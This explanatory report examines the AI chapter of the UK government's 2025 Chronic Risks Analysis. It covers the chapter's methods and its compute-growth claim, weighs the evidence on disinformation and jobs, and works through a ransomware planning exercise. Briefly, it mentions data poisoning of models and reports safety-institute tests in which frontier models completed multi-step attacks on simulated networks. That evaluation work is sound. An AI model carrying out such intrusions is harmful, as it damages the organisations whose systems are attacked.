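# Artificial intelligence in the UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis

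## What is the Chronic Risks Analysis, and how was it made?

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (CRA) assesses 26 long-term risks facing the United Kingdom, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance, state threats and "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's emergency planning, produced the CRA jointly with the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and runs much of the government's work on possible futures. The government published the CRA on 8 July 2025 and presents it as its first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks, according to the GOV.UK page for the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).

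The Chronic Risks Analysis groups the risks under seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitical, environmental, societal, biosecurity and economic. AI is in the technology and cyber security theme, along with cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of global technology companies and end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them.

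### Chronic and acute risks

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* defines a chronic risk as a longer-term challenge that erodes the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. An acute risk is an event severe enough to need an emergency response, such as a flood or a wildfire. Chronic risks cause harm themselves and also make acute risks more likely and more severe. In a foreword, Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, gives the example of climate change, which makes severe weather more likely and more damaging. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gives the example of a pandemic striking when antibiotics no longer worked, which would lead to more deaths from secondary bacterial infections.

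Chronic risks usually unfold over longer periods than acute ones, "but not always", the government wrote in the 2023 register. In practice, ministers also respond to them differently, with changes of strategy and policy for chronic risks and emergency measures for acute ones. AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the government describes advances in AI in the same register as having implications for both.

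The government covers acute risks in separate, older documents. Since the early 2000s it has kept an internal, classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), to which departments, intelligence agencies and outside experts contribute. The public version, the National Risk Register (NRR), first appeared in 2008. The January 2025 edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), covers 89 risks, from rail accidents to nuclear miscalculation. The CRA complements the NRR but comes from a separate process. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025), that the NRR deals with discrete events likely to occur over the next two to five years, and the CRA with longer-term challenges.

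### From the risk register to a separate analysis

The government used to assess chronic and acute risks together, and its 2020 register still had an entry for serious and organised crime, which is now classed as a chronic risk. The split goes back to a review of the NSRA that the Cabinet Office commissioned from the Royal Academy of Engineering in January 2021. The reviewers examined the method behind the 2019 NSRA and compared it with practice elsewhere, using 17 case studies that included Shell's long-range energy scenarios. The Academy's *Building resilience* presents the lessons as seven principles. Some of these reappear in the CRA, notably the advice to consider a range of scenarios and to explore how risks depend on one another. The reviewers also suggested that mapping exercises could help show how chronic and acute risks compound each other.

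The separation of acute and chronic risks followed one of the Academy's recommendations, according to *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, a news item from the University of Sheffield, the university of the review's chair, Joan Cordiner. In the Integrated Review Refresh, a March 2023 update of foreign and security policy, the UK Government attributed the new NSRA method to the Academy's review and to input from government, industry and academia. It called the separation a "key methodological change" and said it was establishing a new process for chronic risks. The 2023 register also credits a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning.

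None of these documents gives a start date for work on the CRA. The NSRA that officials finalised in autumn 2022 already excluded chronic risks, and officials were still developing the replacement process in March 2023. In December 2023, the UK Government (2023) reported in an update on its Resilience Framework that the process was in place and had identified key chronic risks. It named AI among its examples of long-term challenges and promised more detail in 2024. The January 2025 register lists all 26 risks, and in it the government described the analysis as "currently an internal, classified document". The government published the analysis six months later.

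The Covid-19 Inquiry also played a part, though a late one. In a July 2025 progress report, the UK Government (2025) listed the CRA among its actions on the Inquiry's third recommendation, which asked for a better approach to risk assessment. The Inquiry may have helped to make the analysis public, but it cannot have started it, because the process was already running in December 2023, when ministers were still waiting for the Inquiry's report.

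Accounts of AI's place in the 2023 National Risk Register (NRR) conflict. Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, counted AI among the chronic risks that ministers had removed, while Tech Monitor reported that the edition was the first to feature AI. The register does not settle the matter, because it introduces AI as one of several chronic risks "previously found in the NRR". It gave AI a few paragraphs but no scored entry. Those paragraphs mention more harmful misinformation and, if the country handles the technology badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. In January 2025 the government repeated these two examples almost word for word and added AI to its table of 26 chronic risks, under the title that the CRA now uses.

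### How the team worked

The joint team chose the risks by consulting departments, the devolved nations and outside experts. To be included in the NRR, a risk must have a substantial impact on safety, security or critical systems at a national level. The CRA's methodology pages give no such threshold and do not list the candidates the team rejected, so a reader cannot tell why AI has one entry and biosecurity has six.

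For each risk, the team then gathered literature and asked experts in government and universities to challenge it. This evidence is used in every part of an assessment, but it matters most for the description of the current situation.

To look ahead, the team reused existing government scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures used to test plans. Where there were none, the team held workshops to generate ideas, using techniques from GO-Science's *Futures Toolkit*, a manual for officials. The methodology pages do not identify the scenarios or the workshop participants, so the forward-looking passages are harder to check than the evidence, which has footnotes to published sources.

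In the last step, impact mapping, the team recorded which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. The result is a network of risks connected by arrows. An arrow is "reinforcing" if one risk makes another worse and "diminishing" if it lessens the other's effects. The team did this to give policymakers harder combinations of events to test their plans against.

### Why the risks have no scores

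An entry in the NRR starts from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event. The responsible department estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious acts, and converts it to a score from 1 (less than 0.2%) to 5 (more than 25%). The department also rates the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and economic damage. More than 1,000 deaths, for example, rates a 5 for fatalities. The assessment then combines these ratings into one impact score. Readers can use the likelihood and impact scores to compare different risks, such as a pandemic and a drought, on the same grid.

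The CRA does not use the NRR's scoring method. The UK Government says the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. This reason is good as far as it goes, because a percentage chance applies to an event that either happens within a set period or doesn't, and biodiversity loss and the spread of AI are both well under way. Uncertainty alone would have been a weaker reason, because the NRR already accounts for it by giving each score a confidence rating.

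The argument is stronger against likelihood scores than against impact scores, however. The Royal Academy of Engineering wanted decisions to rest on impact and preparedness, with less focus on likelihood, but the CRA scores neither likelihood nor impact. The argument is also stronger for biodiversity loss than for AI, because some of AI's harms could be sudden. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, complained that the 2023 register left AI out of its acute risks, and said AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. Departments could in principle write a worst-case scenario for an AI-assisted cyber attack and score it like any other.

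Without scores, the CRA does not rank AI against the other 25 risks. AI is in the seventh chapter only because the chapters follow the order of the themes. The CRA does count the links between risks, but a risk can have many links and do modest harm. Changes over time are also hard to see. In January 2025 the government could record that its likelihood score for disruption to global oil trade routes had risen from 2 to 3, but if officials become more worried about AI before the next edition of the CRA, readers will have to infer it from the wording. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has asked for a scoring system for chronic risks. It has also asked the government to register them together with the NSRA and NRR risks over a longer timeframe, so that gaps in mitigation are visible.

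Classifying AI as a chronic risk also affects how ministers answer questions about it. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next NRR would include loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside effective human oversight. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jarvis made no commitment and noted that AI is listed as a chronic risk and included in the CRA.

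### What a chapter contains

Every chapter has the same parts in the same order. The one on skills shortages shows the pattern.

| Part of the chapter | What it holds | Example from the skills chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The meaning of the risk | Employers cannot find candidates with the skills for a job, or workers' skills do not match their roles |
| Current evidence | Facts and figures, with footnotes | 7.5 million adults lack essential digital skills for work |
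| Example vulnerabilities | Who or what is most exposed | Rural and coastal areas struggle to attract qualified workers |
| Example mitigations | Policies that address the risk | T Levels, vocational courses with an industry placement |
| Additional benefits from taking action | Gains beyond the reduction in risk | Better healthcare if the NHS fills its skills gaps |
| Possible futures | Short-term trajectories, then longer-term uncertainties | Too few nurses for an ageing population; later, universities that struggle to attract students |
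| Example connections | A diagram of links to other risks | A lack of technical staff leaves organisations open to cyber threats |

The Chronic Risks Analysis gives no probabilities for its possible futures, and its methodology pages do not define "short-term" or "longer-term" in years. Most of the statements use "may" or "could", so it can be hard to tell a development considered nearly certain from one considered remote. The mitigations are examples of what governments have done or are doing, and they "may not represent current government policy". The skills chapter, for instance, includes a visa route that dates from 2020, under an earlier government. The AI chapter's list of mitigations carries the same warning, so it should not be cited as a statement of what ministers now intend.

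The CRA lists 26 risks but assesses only 25. End-to-end encryption has no chapter because its analysis was "under review" at publication. A footnote to the list describes encryption as a rapidly evolving risk with wide implications for national security and public safety. However, according to the methodology pages, each of the 26 risks has an assessment, and encryption still appears among the labels on the impact map at the back.

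### Who it is for, and how long it will last

The government wrote the CRA for people who plan for risks professionally, including emergency planners, charities, businesses of every size, operators of critical infrastructure, academics and policymakers. Policymakers can expect "tailored versions". The CRA also links to separate advice for households on preparing for emergencies.

The CRA provides a five-step exercise for organisations. A mixed group of staff picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. The group keeps the most challenging scenario and traces its consequences from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. It then devises responses and chooses the three most important. The worked example involves AI. Ransomware designed with AI makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe, and firms try to hire cyber security specialists,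 but a skills shortage leaves many firms exposed. Such an exercise can reveal a weak point in a plan, but a firm can't use it to decide how much to spend on AI compared with, say, its supply chains, because that would require scores that the CRA lacks.

The CRA describes itself as "a snapshot in time" and includes no commitment to keep it up to date. The NSRA, by contrast, is now reassessed on a rolling basis, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) has since followed the 2025 register. Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced the CRA, wrote that the government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which can sit until the summer of 2029.

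## What does the AI chapter say, and how well is it supported?

The AI chapter fills pages 40 to 43 of the CRA. In it, the UK government defines AI as machines performing cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning, decision-making and problem-solving. The assessment focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though the government says many of the risks apply to other AI systems. The government expects large economic and social benefits, but also lasting difficulties, because progress may outpace safety measures, people may misuse the technology, and AI may disrupt society and the economy. The chapter does not mention loss of control.

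The evidence is old for a chapter about frontier AI. Eight of the chapter's 14 footnotes cite works from 2023 or earlier, and the only works from 2025, cited in four footnotes, are government strategies, plans or announcements. The examples of what AI can do (generating content, passing exams and making images from text prompts) come from a 2023 GO-Science paper. Popular chatbots could do all three by July 2025, so readers learn little from these examples about what frontier AI can do.

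### Present harms

The chapter's account of present-day AI starts in the 2010s, when developers turned to deep learning, in which a model finds patterns in large datasets without being explicitly programmed for each task. A few large companies already had the data and computers needed for this, and the government links their lead to a concentration of market power.

The chapter lists most of the harms in one long paragraph. Models trained on biased data can make unfair decisions, and the government suggests that a lack of diversity among developers can make this worse. Attackers can "poison" a model by inserting harmful material into its training data. Criminals can use generative AI for fraud and to produce child sexual abuse material. AI can also help people, including those who previously lacked the skill, to create convincing disinformation or carry out cyber attacks. The government says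 that wider use of AI could increase energy consumption, and could worsen global inequality because access to it and ownership of it are unequal.

Few of these points are controversial, but the support is thin. Among the harms in that paragraph, only fraud and child sexual abuse material have footnotes, and bias has two on the same page. None of the harms comes with a figure, so a reader can't tell whether AI's energy use is minor or enough to strain the grid. One sentence also attributes rising privacy and copyright concerns to the use of personal data in training. That explains the privacy concerns but not the copyright ones, which are mostly about books, images, music and other creative work.

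In the chapter's argument about tax, businesses automate cognitive tasks, fewer people have jobs, and the state collects less income tax. But the preceding sentence suggests that frontier AI could lead businesses to combine AI with human workers rather than automate fully, and the list of benefits on the next page includes higher tax revenues. The state also taxes profits and spending, so these claims could all be true if AI raised those by enough to outweigh the lost income tax. The chapter doesn't make that argument, so it leaves unclear whether AI would improve or worsen the public finances.

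### Does training compute double every 3 to 4 months?

The chapter's most precise claim is that training compute, the computing power developers use to train AI models, doubles every three to four months. The UK Government makes this claim twice, once in large type. The next sentence links this growth to the growing capability of AI systems.

The footnote cites the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), by a panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice president. The panel gave the figure but attributed it to a 2018 analysis by OpenAI. Elsewhere, the panel wrote that compute use at the frontier was doubling every six months, and in another chapter, every five to six months. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, had also given the panel evidence of a six-month doubling time since 2010. The CRA therefore repeats the fastest rate in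 its source and omits its 2018 date.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers the largest training runs from 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, to 2017. Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations in each model's design. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, usually a third. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold over the period, and the line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months. The series ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing systems from DeepMind that were exceptionally large for their time. Because the series is short, a few such points at the end make the line steeper. OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last.

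Growth since then has been slower. In *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Doubling times and yearly growth can be compared by converting one to the other. Dividing 12 by the doubling time in months gives the number of doublings in a year, and 2 raised to that number is the growth factor for the year. A 3-month doubling time means four doublings a year, or 16-fold growth, and a 4-month doubling time means three, or eightfold growth. Fivefold growth in a year takes about 2.3 doublings, so each lasts about 5.2 months.

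| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | CRA, fast end | 16-fold | about 1,050,000-fold |
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012 to 2017 | about 12-fold | about 205,000-fold |
| 4 months | CRA, slow end | 8-fold | about 33,000-fold |
| 5.2 months | Epoch AI, since 2020 | 5-fold | about 3,100-fold |
| 6 months | GovAI, since 2010 | 4-fold | about 1,000-fold |

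Even at the fast end of Epoch AI's interval, sixfold a year, compute doubles every 4.6 months, which is slower than any rate in the CRA's range. OpenAI's dataset included systems for games and vision, while Epoch AI's covers only language models. But the CRA says compute is "currently" doubling at the rates it gives, which was wrong for frontier language models in 2025. Over five years, the CRA's rates imply between 10 and 340 times as much growth as Epoch AI's.

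The chapter's broader point still holds after the correction. Fivefold annual growth in compute is still very fast, and compute is only one source of progress. The top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

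### Vulnerabilities, mitigations and benefits

The chapter gives three examples of vulnerability. Biases around race, gender, ability and class could make AI particularly harmful to vulnerable groups. AI is especially likely to automate repetitive work, for example in finance and insurance. Progress in AI may also increase the risk of cyber attacks and allow new attackers to carry them out.

The three example mitigations mostly address the last of these. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI systems, advises governments on the risks and works with other countries. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is meant to strengthen cyber resilience. According to its own announcement (LASR, 2024), it brings together the government, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal. Tech Monitor's *UK wants NATO allies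 to lead AI arms race* reports that its government funding was £8.22 million.

The NHS AI Lab is an odder choice, because it was in its final year or already over when the CRA listed it as a mitigation in July 2025. NHS England's *AI knowledge repository* gives the programme's dates as 2020 to 2025. Ministers launched it in August 2019 with a promised £250 million, but the Department of Health and Social Care later cut the budget to £139 million, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024). A University of Edinburgh evaluation published in April 2025 called for national support to scale up and sustain AI projects, according to Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025). The lab funded an AI Ethics Initiative, which is perhaps the closest that any of the three mitigations comes to addressing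 bias. None of them is aimed at job losses, copyright, energy use or the tax base.

The benefits section lists greater efficiency, growth and possibly a better work-life balance. It also covers medical diagnosis, drug discovery, care for an ageing population, detection of illegal online material, hazard prediction and green technology. Much of the section describes what the country gains by using AI, whereas in other chapters it describes what the country gains by reducing the risk. These differ because a hospital, for example, can adopt a diagnostic tool without making AI any safer.

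The diagnostic claim has some later support. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that the NHS AI Diagnostic Fund has supported millions of scans and helped to shorten turnaround times. This is the government's account of its own programme, and the number of scans measures use rather than accuracy.

### Mistrust, open models and an arms race

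Before its closing diagram of links to risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, the chapter makes four statements about the future. The UK Government lists two as short-term trajectories:

- Disinformation made with AI could erode trust in the government, the media and technology companies, and people hit by job losses may lose the most trust.
- As AI becomes easier to obtain, above all through open-source models, attackers with little skill could become more dangerous.

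It lists the other two as longer-term uncertainties:

- The extent of job displacement, and of new roles, is uncertain.
- Countries seeking economic and military advantage may enter an AI arms race, which would make it harder to reach global agreement on managing misuse.

As elsewhere in the CRA, none of the statements has a date or a probability, so no later event could strictly prove one wrong, but evidence from 2026 can still show whether the processes behind them are under way. Only the arms-race statement has a footnote.

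The most relevant British figures on mistrust come from the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Its 2026 report found that 48% of the public say political misinformation has affected their trust in institutions, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024, and by October 2025 the number had risen to at least 27. This is some evidence of mistrust and of an increase in AI-made falsehoods, but not evidence that one causes the other. The 48% figure is self-reported and covers all political misinformation, whether or not AI was involved. Full Fact also warns that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication.

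Fakes have become harder to spot. According to a December 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, US adults identified AI-generated images from early models by Midjourney, an image-generation company, about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, when guessing would score about 50%. This could feed mistrust even when nobody is deceived, because people who can't recognise a fake have reason to doubt real photographs. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,005 UK adults online between 30 April and 6 May 2026, around the local and devolved elections. Its report, *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026), describes growing public concern about misinformation and trust in online content.

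The evidence supports the direction of the statement but doesn't establish the causal claim. It also doesn't cover the detail about people affected by job losses, which fits poorly with the chapter's treatment of those losses as a longer-term uncertainty. The statement may also be too narrow, because chatbots and AI search tools can mislead people without anyone intending it, and Full Fact (2026) describes these tools as increasingly common starting points for political information. The government has sought better evidence, and in May 2026 the Usher Institute (2026) published a synthesis of 228 review studies on false and misleading information in response to "a need across government".

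The statement about open-source models depends on a real difference in control. Anyone can download such a model and run it privately, so its developer cannot withdraw it or see what people do with it, and users can remove its safeguards. Access is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI calculates from spending on AI chips that the average dollar has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. But training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, so an attacker with few resources depends on some company being willing to give a strong model away.

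The models are also becoming better at cyber tasks. In the UK Government's May 2026 press release *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, ministers cited research showing that AI's cyber security capabilities were advancing faster than ever. These findings make the statement more plausible but do not settle it, because neither measures what an unskilled person can do. A proper test would compare novices who have an open model with novices who have only a search engine.

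The footnote to the arms-race statement cites a government press release about a speech that Pat McFadden, the minister who later introduced the CRA, gave at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024. In the passage that LASR quotes, he said, "We have to stay one step ahead in this new AI arms race." He was talking about defence against cyber attacks, not about global agreement on misuse. He also described the race as already happening, whereas the CRA lists it as a longer-term possibility. The footnote therefore shows little more than that a minister used the phrase.

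The chapter's footnotes include a better source for the economic half of the claim. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the Secretary of State warned that the UK risked falling behind advances in the United States and China.

The UK's 2026 pact with Australia gives some evidence on the claim about agreement. The two countries' AI institutes agreed to share information on frontier capabilities, work together on evaluation methods and exchange research findings. This shows that states can still cooperate on AI risks, which weakens any suggestion that rivalry rules it out. But it is one agreement between two close allies, and allies in an arms race would be expected to share what they know. It doesn't show whether rivals such as the United States and China can agree on managing misuse, which is harder.

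### Will AI replace accountants?

The UK Government's remaining statement is that AI could disrupt some sectors, cause unemployment and reduce training opportunities, but could also open some roles to more people by lowering the skill they require. This prediction is hard to prove wrong because it covers both outcomes. The claim that finance and insurance roles are especially susceptible to automation is easier to check because the chapter cites the Department for Education's *The impact of AI on UK jobs and training* (2023).

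The department adapted an American method. It took ten applications of AI, from translation to playing video games, and 52 human abilities, such as written expression and manual dexterity. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had rated how closely each application relates to each ability. The sum of the ten ratings is an ability's exposure, A. An occupation's score is a weighted average across all 52 abilities:

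Exposure of an occupation = Σ(A × L × I) ÷ Σ(L × I)

Here L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and I is how important it is. Finance and insurance was the most exposed sector, so the CRA is right about the industry. But the CRA describes exposure as susceptibility to automation, when the score "measures the exposure of jobs to AI" and does not distinguish between jobs that AI will aid and jobs it will replace.

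The reference to repetitive tasks also fits poorly. The three most exposed occupations were management consultants and business analysts, then financial managers and directors, then accountants. The department does associate the exposed professions with clerical work, but it also cites International Labour Organization research suggesting that generative AI is more likely to complement most jobs than replace them, and that customer service and administrative work are generally most at risk of full automation.

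The CRA's chapter on skills shortages (pages 123 to 127) goes further, with a forecast that automation will "impact up to a third of UK jobs". "Impact" could mean anything from a new software tool to redundancy. The footnote cites an official bulletin on jobs and vacancies from September 2023, which is an unlikely source for a long-range forecast. The Department for Education reports an emerging consensus that 10% to 30% of UK jobs are highly automatable and could undergo some automation over two decades. The CRA's figure is just above the top of that range. The department calls the net effect on employment unclear and notes a common assumption that new jobs will roughly match those lost.

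Two of the skills chapter's short-term trajectories seem to conflict. In one, AI could gradually replace accountants, software coders and analysts, while professions such as bioengineering and applied AI expand. In the other, AI may raise productivity "rather than entirely replace human input" in customer service, accountancy and graphic design. The chapter also suggests that AI tutoring could help people retrain, and that software engineers may eventually become "AI Prompt Engineers" or "AI ethicists".

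Evidence from 2026 does not settle which is nearer the truth. The Government Digital Service says AI tools in the probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings by June, reducing the administrative burden on frontline staff. That supports the idea that AI can take over a task while people keep the job, although the service could still employ fewer people later. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says AI had already transformed software development, so the CRA was right to pick out coders as exposed. But its five scenarios, as summarised in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to rapid progress with widespread labour displacement. A year after the CRA, the government still regarded the extent of job losses as an open question.

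The two statements about accountancy are consistent if one is about the work and the other is about the number of people who do it. Suppose AI lets each accountant do twice as much, and lower prices raise demand for accountancy by half. Firms would then need 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%, of the accountants they had. AI would have augmented those who remain and replaced a quarter of the profession. If demand more than doubled, firms would need more accountants than before. The outcome depends on how much more each accountant can do and how much more accountancy clients will buy, and the CRA doesn't estimate either.

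## How does the analysis connect AI to other risks?

The diagram at the end of the AI chapter links AI to seven risks, five chronic and two acute. Each link has a short label that describes a harm.

Two of the chronic risks linked to AI are organised crime and fraud. AI could make organised gangs more effective and harder to detect, and make it easier for new ones to form. It could also make fraud more convincing and let criminals automate it. The organised crime chapter includes a real case in which fraudsters used AI-generated videos of Martin Lewis, a consumer finance journalist, to promote scam investments. In the fraud chapter, the UK Government adds that AI could become a powerful tool for detecting scams and money laundering, a benefit missing from the AI diagram.

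The analysis links AI to the dominance of global technology companies in both directions. According to the AI chapter, these companies tend to own frontier AI tools, so the tools add to their power. According to the chapter on the companies, their wealth pays for the development of AI models, which "concentrates AI risk". The two links form a loop, although this isn't stated in either chapter.

The analysis's other links between AI and chronic risks concern disinformation and vulnerable people. Disinformation here covers both false claims about AI and false claims made with it. AI could harm vulnerable people through biased data and job losses, but the chapter on vulnerable people also mentions personalised tutoring and health advice as potential benefits.

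The acute risks that the analysis links to AI are cyber attack, which AI could make more sophisticated, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, because frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons". The quoted label is the AI chapter's only mention of biological weapons, and it has no footnote.

### Links that the AI diagram leaves out

AI comes up in 17 of the 24 other chapters, and nine of their diagrams include it. Seven of those nine diagrams add links that the AI diagram lacks. Another four chapters discuss AI's effect on their risk only in the text.

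| Chapter | Where AI appears | Possible harm | Possible help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Text and diagram | Terrorists use AI for cyber attacks, disinformation and weapon design | None given |
| Digital platforms | Text and diagram | Greater reliance on platforms speeds up data collection for AI | None given |
| Engineering biology | Text and diagram | AI tools help to create new pathogens and toxins | None given |
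| Human biological data | Text and diagram | Future AI uses the data to make pathogens more dangerous | Faster analysis of health data |
| Skills shortages | Text and diagram | AI replaces some workers, who must retrain | Tutoring and higher productivity |
| Plant pests | Diagram only | AI helps to engineer plant pathogens | Farmers spot pests and diseases sooner |
| Demographic change | Diagram only | None given | AI relieves some care work |
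| Cyber security threats | Text only | Opportunistic attackers gain capability quickly | Stronger defences and easier identification of criminals |
| State threats | Text only | States use AI for disinformation and surveillance | None given |
| Animal diseases | Text only | Smallholders struggle to compete with farms that use AI | Better prediction, detection and treatment |
| Foodborne diseases | Text only | Consumers pay for costly tracing technology | Faster tracing of ingredients |

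Together, the diagrams link AI to 12 chronic and two acute risks, twice as many as AI's own diagram shows. The oddest omission is that no diagram links AI to the chronic risk of changing cyber threats, although the cyber chapter discusses AI at length. The diagrams for organised crime, fraud and vulnerable people also omit AI.

Seven chapters never mention AI. They are the four environmental chapters and those on antimicrobial resistance, supply chains and emerging financial systems. Some of these omissions are hard to defend. The AI chapter predicts higher energy use, which matters for climate change, and the climate chapter says hotter weather could overheat data centres. According to the AI chapter, AI will also help discover drugs, but the chapter on drug-resistant infections doesn't mention this. Human infectious disease has no chapter of its own, though the CRA's closing analysis says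 that AI and engineering biology together could reduce the risk of human disease by designing new vaccines.

### What can a count of links show?

In that closing analysis (pages 128 to 132), the government ranks risks by their number of direct links. Challenges to international institutions affect the largest number of other risks and vulnerabilities, because countries that fail to coordinate find it harder to deal with climate change, terrorism or new technologies. State threats have the most links counting both directions, and 11 of these lead to acute risks. Terrorism, cyber security and climate change tie for second. The dominance of technology companies affects 19 risks and vulnerabilities, while only two chronic risks affect it. The government concludes that work on other risks is unlikely to do much about this dominance, and that addressing it will require separate measures.

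AI is in none of these rankings. Other risks take the top four places for total links, so AI could be fifth or close to last. The full impact map would show its position, but the CRA includes only a section of the map, and the UK Government's web page for the CRA has no other document. The chapter diagrams can't show where AI ranks because they give only examples, and they don't always match the rankings. In the diagrams, three risks seem to add to the dominance of technology companies (AI, reliance on digital platforms and weak international institutions), which is one more than the ranking allows.

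Even a complete map would show little about the size of an effect, because every link counts as one. Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, described the scale of the link between state threats and cyber security in a lecture at RUSI, a defence and security think tank. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believes that about 75% involved states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That link therefore represents roughly 150 incidents in a year, but it counts the same as the link from disinformation to pollution, which exists because false advice about waste disposal can lead people to pollute.

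The counts also depend on how the team divided risks into entries. Biosecurity has six entries, so a technology that affects people, crops and livestock can have several links there. AI has only one, but if the team had split it into misuse, job losses and market power, every risk affected by all three would have gained two incoming links, even though the underlying risks were the same. The rankings also don't separate harmful links from helpful ones, so AI that eases care work could add as much to a total as AI that designs a weapon.

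For these reasons the conclusion about technology companies is doubtful. AI may well be one of the two risks that add to their dominance, and one strong link can matter more than ten weak ones. Counting links is more useful for deciding who should talk to whom. A department working on AI can see from the diagrams that it needs contacts in farming, social care and counter-terrorism, though not which contact matters most.

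### Working through the ransomware example

The CRA's exercise for organisations shows how a planner can use the links despite these limits. Its example of AI-designed ransomware (malicious software that locks data until the victim pays) ends with many firms exposed because of a skills shortage. The illustration below continues the example for an imaginary laboratory that runs blood tests for several hospitals.

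In the first year the laboratory advertises two security jobs and fills neither, because banks and technology companies pay more. The exercise then sets out three rings of consequences.

- **Two to three years:** An attack locks the laboratory's test results for a week, and hospitals postpone operations. Something similar happened in 2024, when a ransomware attack on the pathology supplier Synnovis affected thousands of procedures and appointments across six NHS trusts. The CRA asks for political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental effects at this stage. Here they might include questions in Parliament, lost contracts, anxious patients, a hurried replacement of old computers and an investigation by regulators. The environmental effects would be slight.
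- **Three to five years:** Insurers raise their prices. The laboratory gives up on recruiting and pays a large outside company to run its security, and its competitors do the same.
- **Five to twenty years:** Most of the country's laboratories depend on the same two or three security companies, so a failure at one of them could halt blood tests in several regions at once.

The scenario began with AI, cyber threats and skills, and led to a fourth chronic risk that the group had not chosen, the dominance of technology companies. Finding connections like this is the best reason to do the exercise. The CRA also tells groups to look for possible benefits in a bleak future. In this scenario, AI might find and repair weaknesses so cheaply that the laboratory needs fewer specialists and the skills shortage no longer matters.

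The group then sorts its responses into five kinds.

| Kind of response | Meaning in the CRA | Illustration for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | Change something now to reduce the impact | Keep copies of test results offline |
| Adapt | Change something to cope with the impact | Rehearse a week of working on paper |
| Exploit | Take advantage of something | Use AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems |
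| Continue | Keep doing what works regardless | Train staff and keep basic security certification |
| Terminate | Begin closing something down | Retire machines that no longer receive security updates |

Finally, the group picks three priorities: offline copies, the paper rehearsal and the retirement of old machines. These are sensible choices for a group without probabilities, because they help whether AI ends up favouring attackers or defenders.

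### How do the cyber and biological links look in 2026?

The evidence linking AI to cyber risk is now much better than what the CRA offered. The cyber chapter relied on a 2024 NCSC judgement that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, though unevenly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

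AISI has also measured the length of tasks that AI models can complete alone. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

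AISI also runs longer tests on simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. But these networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The task measurements are also limited because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

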